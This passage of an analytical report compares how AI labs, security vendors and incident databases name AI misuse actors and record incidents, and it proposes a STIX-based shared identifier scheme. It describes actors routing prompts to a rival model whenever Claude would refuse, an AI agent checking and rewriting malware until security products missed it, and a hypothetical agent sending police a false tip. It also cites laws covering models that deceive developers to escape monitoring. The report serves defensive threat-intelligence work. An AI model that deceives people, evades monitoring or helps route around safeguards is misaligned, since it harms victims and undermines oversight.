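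If that reading is right, a change of attribution would make the numbers misleading, as it would CrowdStrike's animal names. The pattern also has exceptions, such as GTG-04001, a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, whose number starts with 0.

A group's number can also change. The espionage group that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, its best-known case, was called GTG-1002 when Guru and colleagues analysed it in June 2026. Three months later, Anthropic referred to a previously reported "GTG-10002". This is presumably the same group with a digit added to fit a longer format, though the extra digit could be a typing error. Either way, software that looks for exact matches will count two groups.

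Some misuse actors get no label. Anthropic describes five cases of worrying biological research under headings such as "Case study 1", and withholds the names of the institutions and countries. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that they meant harm, so it had a good reason not to call them a threat group. But without a label, other labs have no shared name to use if they come across the same people.

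OpenAI's nicknames usually describe what an operation did. OpenAI called the two Chinese campaigns in its June 2026 report "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs". Its October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers Operation "Dark Clark" from Russia and Operation "Bogus Bylines" from Iran.

Naming the operation helps when some of the people in it are innocent. The Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. An operation's name can cover their work without calling them Russian agents. But the same operators may get a new name with every campaign. OpenAI calls the earlier operation that shared images with Tech and Tariffs "Nine-emdash Line", so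 the names don't show that the two may be connected.

OpenAI's hacking cases from October 2025 have plainer titles. In "Phishing and scripting support", OpenAI said the activity overlapped with groups that the vendors Proofpoint and Volexity call UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388. In "Russian-speaking malware tooling", OpenAI linked the accounts to criminal groups because the users posted evidence of their work in the groups' Telegram channel. In February 2026, OpenAI called a Russian content farm Rybar, the name by which it was already publicly known.

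Google and Microsoft treat AI use as one more fact about a threat actor. A reader should therefore be able to follow a group from a misused Gemini account to a break-in that Mandiant investigated, although Google began replacing many of its names in July 2026. This approach works well for tracking hackers who use AI, but less well for people who misuse a model without breaking into anything, since a security vendor may never have had a reason to name them.

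### What Anthropic claims about GTG-20006

GTG-20006 is a good case for comparing a lab's label with a vendor's, because Anthropic and Microsoft both published detailed accounts of what seems to be the same activity.

Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and companies that make military drones. The group automated much of its work with AI. Its agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until the products could not. The group also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests to servers that tried to infect their devices.

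Anthropic wrote that its attribution of the group was "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard", Microsoft's name for APT29. It added that one operator was a Russian speaker whose methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage. It also noted that Microsoft had published a report in July on the method used against the hotel guests, under the name CaptiveCrunch.

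Microsoft (2026) uses the name CaptiveCrunch for a campaign it attributes to Storm-2945. It considers Storm-2945 a "sub-cluster" of Midnight Blizzard because of its choice of victims, method of stealing email and technical similarities to another sub-cluster, Storm-2372. Together, the two companies make four separate claims, but neither claims that two names refer to exactly the same actor.

| Names | Who connects them | What the connection is |
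|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard | Anthropic | The attribution is consistent with public reporting |
| GTG-20006 and CaptiveCrunch | Anthropic | The actor used the method that Microsoft described |
| CaptiveCrunch and Storm-2945 | Microsoft | The cluster carried out the campaign |
| Storm-2945 and Midnight Blizzard | Microsoft | The cluster is part of the larger group |
| GTG-20006 and Storm-2945 | Neither company | The reader has to infer it |

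The last row is probably the closest match. Both companies describe hijacked hotel networks, fake software updates, malware that stops security software from updating itself, and the theft of cloud email through genuine sign-in pages. Anthropic lists a program called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft describes one called CornFlake that poses as a "Cloud Sync Service". These are probably the same program, although neither company has said so. The two lists of malware have no names in common, so readers have to match the tools before they can match the actors.

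A similar method would be weak evidence by itself. Microsoft saw some similarities between CaptiveCrunch and an earlier operation by Forest Blizzard, another Russian group, but still attributed CaptiveCrunch to Storm-2945. The two labs may also cover different amounts of activity. Anthropic's case includes hijacked WhatsApp accounts, access to private camera streams and the theft of more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Microsoft's report covers the hotel campaign and related phishing. Storm-2945 may have done all of this, or Microsoft may attribute some of it to another cluster.

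The match may rest on more evidence than was published. Microsoft thanked both Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so its analysts could have compared private evidence with Anthropic's. But that help also means the two reports don't independently confirm each other. Anthropic relied on public reporting for the link to Midnight Blizzard, and it had helped with some of the reporting available by then. Microsoft did not say what OpenAI contributed, so it isn't clear whether the group also used ChatGPT.

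A news article then introduced more names. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reported that the activity "aligned with" Midnight Blizzard, "also known as" BlueBravo, APT29 and Cozy Bear. The two phrases make different claims, but a program that collects aliases could easily treat them as the same and give GTG-20006 every name that APT29 has. That would also equate GTG-20006 with the whole of ICE RELIC, Google's name for the group, although Google links UNC7005, its own label for Storm-2945, to ICE RELIC with only moderate confidence.

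An accurate entry in an alias table would list GTG-20006 as overlapping with Storm-2945 and probably part of Midnight Blizzard, but Microsoft's table has no column for these relationships.

### One number for several criminals

GTG-50014 covers a much looser set of people. They are suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals large amounts of data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several clusters of activity, and the affiliates seemed to have their own tools and methods. But Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they were part of the same overall operation.

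One French-speaking operator, who used three aliases, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Many extortionists steal credentials, copy customer data and demand payment, so these shared aims are fairly weak evidence of a single group. Anthropic may have stronger evidence that it has not published.

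The number can also mislead people about what the group does. Later in the September report, Anthropic describes GTG-50014 as a "crew harvesting credentials from mobile applications". This fits the French-speaking operator much better than the affiliate who attacked the software provider. If a second lab had banned only that affiliate, its investigators might read Anthropic's short description and wrongly conclude that the cases were unrelated. Conversely, an alias table that equated GTG-50014 with ShinyHunters would overstate the connection, because Anthropic only suspects that these people are affiliates of the collective.

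Other GTG numbers refer to still more varied things:

- GTG-50029 is a single hacktivist.
- GTG-34001 covers three accounts, each connected to a different Iranian propaganda institution.
- GTG-24015 covers four people who produced content for several Russian state media outlets.
- GTG-16005 is an operation by people affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, whom Anthropic accuses of copying Claude's abilities on a huge scale.

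Each of these groupings may be useful to Anthropic's investigators, but another lab would need to know whether a number stands for a person, an employer or a common purpose before matching its own cases to them. Mandiant's UNC labels are easier to interpret in this respect because they are known to be provisional.

### What 832 banned accounts looked like

Guru and colleagues tried to describe misuse actors by what they did instead of who they were. They summarised the activity of each of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, identified the techniques used and matched them to the ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, spread across all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, or stages of an attack. The team included only some of the accounts banned in that period because they needed enough detail to identify techniques.

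A typical account used AI for 16 different techniques, and 560 accounts (67%) used it to develop malware. Because most accounts used AI in similar ways, techniques are a poor way to tell people apart. Saha and colleagues found the same for ordinary threat actors.

The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which added up the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase. The strongest marker of high risk was using AI to move between computers inside a victim's network. Only 54 accounts did this, and they averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

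GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100, although it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group was unusual because its AI agent linked the steps together, carried them out and decided what to do next with little human involvement.

All 13,873 observations fitted existing ATT&CK categories, but Guru and colleagues found no ATT&CK ID for an AI that runs a whole attack, changes course as it goes or acts without human intervention. Two labs could therefore record the same IDs for an actor and both leave out its most important feature. Anthropic has been discussing with MITRE how to extend the catalogue.

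New MITRE numbers for techniques would make the labs' descriptions more complete, but they probably wouldn't help much to identify anyone. A technique that pointed to one group in 2025 may describe hundreds by the time MITRE numbers it. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of actor it investigated, and anyone can now download tools that provide much of the same automation.

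### Does skill still reveal who is behind an attack?

Anthropic argues that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Analysts used to infer a government's involvement partly from the skill and labour an attack required. In Anthropic's recent cases, a lone hacktivist, a set of criminals and a group of state spies each ran campaigns against many victims, which would previously have required a team.

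The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is a small number of cases that Anthropic chose because they were notable. The analysis of 832 accounts offers only indirect support, because it did not test whether skill helps analysts identify the user. It found a weak correlation of 0.28 between an actor's technical skill and the rest of its risk score, which suggests that skill is a poor guide to how dangerous an AI user is.

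Anthropic still sometimes uses sophistication as a clue. It judged from the breadth and sophistication of GTG-17003's research that this China-based actor, who researched American microwave weapons, used "state-grade tradecraft". Similarly, Google has described UNC7005 as less skilled than UNC6293, another cluster that it links to the same Russian group. If AI can make up for poor skills, such differences may fade, and analysts could lose one reason for keeping two clusters separate.

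Anthropic now considers intent the main difference between state and criminal actors. Labs can judge intent more easily than vendors because they can read what a user asked for. But a user can lie in a prompt, as the GTG-1002 operators did.

### Actors who used several labs' models

The clearest case of two labs finding the same activity comes from Kenya. OpenAI told Anthropic about suspicious activity by someone who had returned to its service after earlier enforcement. Anthropic investigated and found a person, now labelled GTG-54004, who used Claude to write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, made to look like the views of ordinary Kenyans. Anthropic did not explicitly say that OpenAI had banned the same person, but the tip led its investigators to the account. Anthropic also did not give OpenAI's name for the operation, so readers have no name to search for when looking for OpenAI's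 side of the case.

A Chinese app studio, GTG-15001, used different companies' models for different tasks. It ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for real people hired to make the apps look genuine, and an image model produced profile pictures. Anthropic passed the details to the other providers but did not publicly name those companies.

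The Chinese lab Zhipu (GTG-16006) divided its work similarly. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of another American lab's best model by having that model solve security puzzles, and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic did not name the other lab here either.

In one of the biology cases, a platform for life-science researchers divided its prompts according to the labs' safeguards. If Claude was likely to refuse a prompt, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. The competitor would therefore have received the most sensitive requests and Anthropic more of the ordinary ones, so neither company's records would have fairly represented the research. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and alerted the other affected labs, but the platform's operator regained access within days.

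In other cases, a lab has only indirect evidence that an actor used other labs' models. GTG-54006, which produced fake news in Bangladesh, asked Claude to write prompts for images that Claude could not create, and Anthropic inferred that the actor used the prompts with other models. OpenAI made a similar inference in 2025 about a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, stole an AI company's keys to several providers' models and used stolen keys for further attacks, but Anthropic did not specify which of those models the criminal used.

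### Whether the labs' reports can be joined

Readers can sometimes connect different labs' reports on hackers through a vendor's name for the group. If OpenAI published a case that it linked to Midnight Blizzard, a reader could connect that case to GTG-20006. But the connection would be only as reliable as the weaker of the two attributions, and labs have good reason to use cautious phrases such as "consistent with" and "overlapped with". The cases involving the Kenyan tweets, the dating apps and the biology platform have no vendor's name, so readers can't connect them to other reports this way.

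Labs can also use published indicators to track misuse across companies. Anthropic released web domains and a network address for the dating apps, which another lab could search for in its own records. Martin points out that Anthropic's September report includes indicators that security teams can use, unlike similar reporting from OpenAI. Outsiders can compare two labs' indicators only if both labs publish them.

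Linking cases because they share a target is riskier. "Teacher Li", a Chinese dissident whose X account is @whyyoutouzhele, appears in both OpenAI's June report and Anthropic's September report. The people behind OpenAI's Data Center Bandwagon case tried to generate insults against him, and OpenAI believes they worked for a private company with provincial government clients. Anthropic's GTG-14021 monitored his account, and Anthropic connects that work to a city's cyber police. OpenAI also reported in February that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement was harassing him. He is prominent enough that several unrelated teams could easily have targeted him, and neither lab claims a link between the June and September cases.

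Accounts can be just as misleading when people reach a model through a reseller. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba had used, and Alibaba switched to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who assumed that each account belonged to one actor would have mistaken three competing companies for one.

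Sometimes users don't know which model they are using. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese lab that makes the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with China's military, thought Kimi was analysing surveillance footage of a person. Anthropic labels the operation GTG-16002 and attributes it to Moonshot, but the person who misused the model in the surveillance case was Moonshot's customer.

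## How AI incident databases record events, and why their records do not join up

Labs and vendors keep lists of actors. AI incident databases instead collect events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and give each one a number. If two labs' reports about the same misuse led to the same numbered record, a reader could connect them even if the labs used different names for the people involved.

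The four collections that come up most often are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository (short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), the OECD's AI incidents monitor and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. They define incidents differently and use different data fields to describe them.

### How the AI Incident Database makes a record

The AIID distinguishes reports from incidents, as Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' short account of what happened, with its own number, and can have many reports attached. A later article, lawsuit or official inquiry about the same event is added to the existing record.

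This design would suit the labs' cases well. If OpenAI published its own report on the Kenyan tweets case, an editor could attach that report and Anthropic's to one incident without deciding which lab's label was right. The editor would still need to know that both reports described the same operation.

A new incident must pass five tests. The source must describe a specific event, an AI system must be identifiable, the system must have helped cause the event, someone or something must have been harmed or nearly harmed, and the evidence must be adequate. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

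That question could exclude much misuse. The theft in the pump case would arguably fail the test, even though both labs banned the user, because a capable intruder could have carried it out without either lab's model. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign passes easily because Claude carried out much of the attack itself.

AIID editors count an event as a near miss only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. A worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot counts, but a robot stopping itself after detecting its own abnormal movement usually doesn't. By the same logic, a request that a model refuses is not a near miss, and it is unclear whether a lab's decision to ban an account counts as outside intervention. Aggregate studies such as the analysis of 832 banned accounts don't qualify either. At most they become "issues", the AIID's term for hazards that have not yet led to a specific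 event.

The finished record has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters and an optional note. Four more fields give the alleged developer of the AI system, its alleged deployer, the parties harmed or nearly harmed, and the systems involved. No field is specifically for misuse actors, so attackers go in the deployer field, along with employers, schools and hospitals that use AI for ordinary work. When an attacker's name is unknown, editors should, under the guide, enter a class such as "scammers" or "information manipulation actors", so readers can at least search for some of the misuse.

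### A registry that resembles an alias table

The AIID takes the names in these four fields from one shared registry, and it has many of the same problems as alias tables. Each person, company or product should have one main name, with abbreviations, translations and former names as aliases. When editors merge two entries, the retired entry's number redirects to the surviving entry. Atherton and McGregor warn that similar names don't prove that two entries refer to the same entity, and that editors can't undo a merge through the ordinary interface.

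One advantage of the registry over the table from Microsoft and CrowdStrike is that editors can record a relationship between two entries without merging them. If they had a source, they could link GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard and still keep the two separate.

The AIID also automatically lists "related entities" that appear in the same incidents. The list can include a developer, an attacker and a victim, so a program that treated these names as aliases would record attackers and their victims as the same entity.

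### What the other collections hold

AIAAIC covers more than the AIID. It records controversies as well as incidents, and its definition includes events that could have caused harm. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, object to AIAAIC's entries on smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre, industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre, and a lawsuit over the use of copyrighted work in training. The first two are not about anything an AI system did. They are reasonable entries for a repository of controversies, but they make AIAAIC's totals hard to compare with the AIID's. In September 2024, AIAAIC had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, while the AIID had 759 incidents supported by more than 3,500 reports.

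In a second paper, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that the AIID and AIAAIC had only six fields in common: number, title, description, date, deployer and developer. Even six may be too many, since their other paper says AIAAIC has no field for a summary. Only AIAAIC recorded countries, sectors and technologies, and only the AIID recorded who was harmed. AIAAIC showed its details of harms only to premium members.

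Both databases number their incidents, but neither had a field for the other's number. AIAAIC submitted 25 of the 657 incidents that the AIID held in May 2024, so those events presumably have a number in each database. Adding the two databases' totals would count them twice.

The AIID also depends on a few people. Four named individuals had submitted about half of its incidents by then, and the reports came mostly from American and British news outlets. Submission is voluntary and open to anyone.

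The OECD's monitor collects incidents from the international press as they appear. The *AI Incidents* page says that incidents in the media and in academic publications are probably only a small subset of the total. The OECD plans to accept outside submissions. Until it does, the monitor is unlikely to include a case that a lab describes in a report but no journalist covers.

MIT's tracker focuses on classifying incidents, using two schemes from MIT's AI Risk Repository, one for causes and one for types of risk. The AI Incident Database describes a project that applied both schemes, along with a scale for the severity of harm, to its own incidents. Such a project adds detail to existing records but does not provide a second, independent report of an event.

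### Near misses and repeated events

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) states that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. The main disagreement is over events that caused no harm. The AIID includes near misses, and AIAAIC includes potential harm. The OECD requires actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to it a "hazard". A voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops at the last moment is therefore an incident under the AIID's definition but a hazard under the OECD's.

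The AIID added a separate category of "issues" because, two years after its public launch, it had a backlog of submissions that did not meet its definition of an incident (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). In 2024 its editors said they would bring "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards", but the October 2026 guide still uses "issues".

Database editors also have to decide when to count repeated events as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to families being falsely accused of fraud. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, and editors could count the scandal as one incident or each family's case as a separate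 one.

Influence operations are difficult to record for the same reason. The AIID has one record for Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine, another for Russian disinformation in Latin America and a third for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. The first two describe long-running efforts, and the third describes a particular event. The AIID's current guide allows a campaign and one of its parts to have separate records if the part is well documented and useful to find by itself. The guide also includes "variants", which are distinct events that involve the same AI system, similar causes and similar harms.

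These choices greatly affect the count. The Chinese dating-app operation chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Under its rules, the AIID would probably record this as one incident, while a database that counted victims could record 25,000. Both counts are valid, but a researcher who combined them would learn very little about how common such scams are.

### Several classifications, but preferably one definition

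*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that inconsistent definitions of incidents need fixing but inconsistent classifications do not. A definition determines which events people must report, so companies that operate under several definitions have conflicting duties. People use a classification to answer a question about an event that is already in the database, and a database can use several classifications at once.

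Two of the schemes the AIID hosts show why this is useful. An engineer would want the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which records what the AI was for, what technology it used and why it failed. A regulator might instead want the taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which records what harm resulted and whether it was tangible, such as an injury, or intangible, such as a violation of rights.

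The argument is convincing because someone can add a missing label years later, but only if the database includes the event. Different definitions are also less of a problem if a broad archive marks which of its records would meet the narrower ones. Readers could then choose the definition they need, much as they choose a classification.

The AIID's several classification schemes are less useful because they have been applied to only some incidents. In 2024, when the database had more than 750 incidents, 214 had labels from the CSET taxonomy and 188 from the taxonomy of failures. According to Sidhu and colleagues, there was still no scheme that covered the whole database by July 2026.

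Misuse also fits poorly into a classification of technical failures. If a criminal makes a convincing deepfake, the AI system has worked as designed. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with the taxonomy of failures. MIT's causal scheme handles misuse better because it classifies cases by whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. GTG-1002 would presumably be classed as human, intentional and after deployment, but so would almost every other case in the labs' reports.

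### Attempts at a common format

The OECD has had the most influence on a common format. According to its *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, it started with 88 criteria from four sources, including the AIID and its own monitor, and reduced them to 29. Seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident, the type and severity of the harm, and the AI system's connection to it. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out the result and treats intentional misuse as one way an AI system can be connected to an incident.

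Agarwal and Nene proposed a schema of 30 fields, four of which hold details about the submitter and stay private. They combined the fields of the AIID and AIAAIC and added several that both lacked, including the AI application's version and the incident's severity and causes. The schema has fields for who developed the system, who deployed it and who was affected, but none for a misuse actor. Its only identifier is its own incident number.

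Sidhu and colleagues designed a template for reports that develop over time. Whoever receives the first report assigns the incident a number, which the reporter uses in later reports. Reporters also mark dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown, which suits facts that emerge slowly. The template has nowhere to name a misuse actor, and the closest option is "user behaviour", in a list of contributing factors. Two labs that reported the same actor would receive separate numbers, unless the recipient noticed the connection.

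In March 2026 the European standards body ETSI published *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2*, which sets out a format meant for software to read. The format has 30 fields, of which eight are required. One required field is the format's version number, and the other seven closely follow the OECD's approach.

Two fields in ETSI's format would cause trouble for anyone tracking misuse. The field for how the AI system was connected to an incident includes the option "overreliance and intentional misuse", which puts a user who trusted a chatbot too much in the same category as a user who stole data with it. Another field lists the organisations that "developed and/or deployed" the AI. The AIID records these two roles separately, so converting its records to ETSI's format would lose the distinction between the lab that built a model and the attacker who used it.

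The format also has more basic mistakes. The list of severity levels contains "incident" twice, and the machine-readable version, as printed, is missing commas and quotation marks, so ordinary software would reject it. These mistakes are easy to fix, but they suggest that few people had tried to use the format before publication.

ETSI designed the wider framework to be decentralised, so that organisations can keep their own collections and tell others where to find them. It is modelled on Global CVE, a decentralised system supported by Luxembourg's CIRCL for numbering software flaws. The framework defines an identifier for each AI incident, but the 30-field format has no field for that identifier or for the incident's number in another database. A reporter can only give a web address for supporting material or use the field for additional information. The series also includes a part for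 security incidents, where a field for the misuse actor would fit better.

A worldwide standard is further off. The OECD asked the international standards organisations ISO and IEC to adapt its framework, and they began in July 2025. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a set of slides by the project's editor, Garris, describes a working draft with 36 data elements and a target date of October 2027. The original proposal, summarised in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, covered only incidents that "have occurred". The draft now includes near misses, which departs from the OECD's definition, but it still aims to be compatible with the OECD's fields.

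The draft will not specify who must report, when or to whom. Its editor has compared it with CVE, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems and several other reporting systems, and expects it to complement them by describing the AI system and the harm. This is a sensible division of work, but someone else would still have to describe the actor.

### GTG-1002 as a database record

The table illustrates what the AIID's guide and ETSI's format would each preserve in a record of GTG-1002, based on what Anthropic published.

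| Question | AI Incident Database | ETSI format |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the AI? | Developer: Anthropic | Developed and/or deployed: Anthropic |
| Who used it? | Deployer: GTG-1002 | The same field, if the reporter includes the user |
| What was the AI? | Systems: Claude Code, AI agent systems | Product: Claude Code |
| Was it misuse? | Stated in the description | "Overreliance and intentional misuse" |
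| Who was affected? | The organisations attacked, by name or class | A class such as "business" or "government" |
| How many incidents? | One campaign, perhaps with separate records for well-documented victims | The reporter decides |

The AIID's version is better for tracking because it names the group in a searchable field. It still doesn't record in structured form how confident Anthropic was in its attribution, or which ATT&CK techniques the group used. An editor could put the confidence in the description, but a program would have trouble finding it there.

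AIAAIC's definition would also cover the campaign, since it became public and caused harm. The OECD's definition covers a "series of events", so the handful of confirmed break-ins could make the whole campaign an incident. A stricter reader might count only those break-ins as incidents and treat the failed attempts as hazards. In slides from a workshop at NIST, the examples of AI incidents include a very similar case, in which a state actor uses several accounts with one AI provider for hacking.

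These records would be hard to join by their numbers. The most practical link is probably the web address of Anthropic's own report, which both the AIID and ETSI's format can store. Under the AIID's guide, editors should prefer original public documents and remove tracking codes from addresses, which makes matching easier. But matching by address fails if one database cites Anthropic and another cites a newspaper. It also can't connect two labs' reports on the same actor, since each report has its own address.

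### An incident with no misuse actor

Some incidents may not involve a human misusing the AI. In a hypothetical case, a lab tests an AI agent with access to the live internet, and the agent submits a false tip about an unsolved crime to a police website. The police mark the tip as spam.

Nobody asked the agent to deceive the police, so a field for the misuse actor should be empty. If a format required that field, whoever filled it in would have to name either the lab, which did not intend the act, or the model itself. Either entry would record an accident as misuse. The AIID's fields are more flexible because they would list the lab as both developer and deployer, and neither term implies bad intent.

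The databases could still differ on whether this counts as an incident. The AIID normally excludes errors that stay inside testing, but this error would have reached a real police department. An editor could count the wasted police time as harm, or treat the spam marking as an outside intervention that prevented harm. If the spam marking prevented harm, the tip would be a hazard at most under the OECD's definition.

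The case also shows why an event and an actor need separate records. GTG-1002 would have both an event record and an actor record, while the false tip would have only an event record. If a lab bans someone before any harm occurs, that person would have only an actor record and may never appear in an incident database.

### What the law requires

Labs have to report some incidents to public authorities, but the legal definitions are much narrower than the databases'. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition excludes near misses. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Article 73 sets reporting deadlines of two days for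 disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for everything else.

Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. Critical safety incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm results.

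An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act referred to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. The final text, amended in 2026, adopts California's term and definition. Reports from the two states should therefore be easier to compare with each other than with reports from Europe.

Most ordinary misuse seems to fall outside all three laws. The Kenyan tweets and the dating apps caused no deaths and disrupted no infrastructure. GTG-1002 broke into several organisations, but nothing Anthropic published suggests harm on the scale that the California and New York laws cover. The hypothetical police tip wouldn't fit their definition either, because the model would have misled the police rather than its developer, and there would have been no obvious catastrophic risk.

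Europe's reference to fundamental rights is more open to interpretation. It might cover the case of GTG-50029, the hacktivist who took records of people's political opinions, if Claude's part in the theft was enough to count as indirectly leading to a breach of those rights. But Article 73 concerns high-risk AI systems, and a general-purpose model is not automatically one. The European Commission has published a separate reporting template for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

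Reports under these laws also go to authorities, so other labs may never see them. McGregor wrote in June 2026 that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such reports on a large scale did not yet exist. A bill introduced in the US Congress that month, H.R. 9333, would define many terms, including misuse, accidents and security incidents, and would start with voluntary reporting. McGregor expected that agreeing on the terms and thresholds would be politically difficult.

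## What a shared identifier and record format would need

None of the AI incident formats has a field made for misuse actors, and the alias tables for hacking groups can't show that one group is only part of another. A format for tracking misuse across labs would have to solve both problems. The design below is a proposal that no lab or standards body has adopted. It is meant to avoid repeating past naming mistakes, and it reuses existing standards where they fit.

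Most of the reused parts come from STIX, the standard format for exchanging threat intelligence. Members of OASIS, an industry standards body, approved the current version, 2.1, in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021). *STIX v2.1* (OASIS, 2025) is a corrected edition. In STIX, each thing and each link between two things is an object with its own ID. A link can therefore have an author and a date, which a row in an alias table usually lacks.

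### Six kinds of record

Several bad matches began when people treated different kinds of things as the same. Grizzly Steppe was an operation, but MISP Galaxy listed it as another name for a group. Guru and colleagues counted 832 accounts as 832 actors. The proposal has six kinds of record, illustrated here with the hypothetical pump case.

| Record | What it describes | In the pump case | Closest STIX object |
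|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Something a company saw | The domain the small program contacted | Observed data |
| Account | One login at one lab | The account that drafted the supplier's email | User account |
| Activity cluster | Observations and accounts that analysts think belong together | The three linked intrusions | Intrusion set |
| Actor | The person or group believed to be responsible | Nobody identified yet | Threat actor |
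| Campaign | Activity with a common aim over a period | A series of thefts of design drawings | Campaign |
| Incident | One event that caused or nearly caused harm | The theft at the pump maker | Incident |

Under this scheme, Grizzly Steppe would be a campaign linked separately to APT29 and APT28, so nobody would need to treat the two groups as one. STIX already has a link type for this, "attributed-to". Its link for duplicates can only connect two objects of the same type, so software that enforces the rule would reject a campaign marked as a duplicate of a group. STIX also has separate objects for malware and tools, which would have helped with Winnti.

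STIX also distinguishes between a cluster and an actor. OASIS defines an intrusion set as behaviour and resources that seem to come from a single organisation, whether or not that organisation is known. A threat actor is the actual person or group, who may support several intrusion sets or move from one to another. In an OASIS example, one campaign plants false information on a political party's website and another floods its servers with traffic. Both campaigns belong to one intrusion set, and a separate threat actor object is linked to the invented country of Franistan.

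MITRE's *The ATT&CK Specification* shows that ATT&CK stores groups as intrusion sets. So G0016, the ATT&CK ID for APT29, formally identifies a body of activity rather than the Russian intelligence service behind it.

Analysts may not yet believe that a single organisation is responsible for an early cluster, so an intrusion set is an imperfect match. STIX has a looser object, the "grouping", for items that share a context such as an open investigation. A grouping would suit GTG-50014, Anthropic's number for a loose set of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates.

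Labs would rarely need all six records. The false police tip, for example, would need only an incident record. An account could also link to several clusters, which would suit the fraudulent accounts that carried requests from more than one Chinese company.

### Identifiers without meaning

The proposal gives every record a long random code instead of a label like Anthropic's GTG numbers or CrowdStrike's animal names, which can become misleading when an attribution changes. Software would use the code, though people could still say "Fancy Bear" in conversation.

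The usual identifier is a UUID, a code long enough that organisations can generate their own with practically no risk of duplicates. A STIX identifier is the object's type followed by a UUID. MISP also uses UUIDs, and Dulaunoy's *MISP galaxy format* (2023) requires anyone who updates or transfers an entry to preserve its UUID. Random codes also can't reveal sensitive information. Dulaunoy and Bourmeau warn that a threat actor's name may contain a sensitive reference to a case, and tell analysts to check for this before releasing it.

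A lab could assign an identifier as soon as it opened a case, without waiting for a central office. The drawback is that two labs investigating the same person would create two identifiers. Links between the labs' records would show how they were related. Requiring a single identifier would force someone to decide too early whether two reports describe the same actor, because outsiders usually can't test this as they can with reports of a software flaw.

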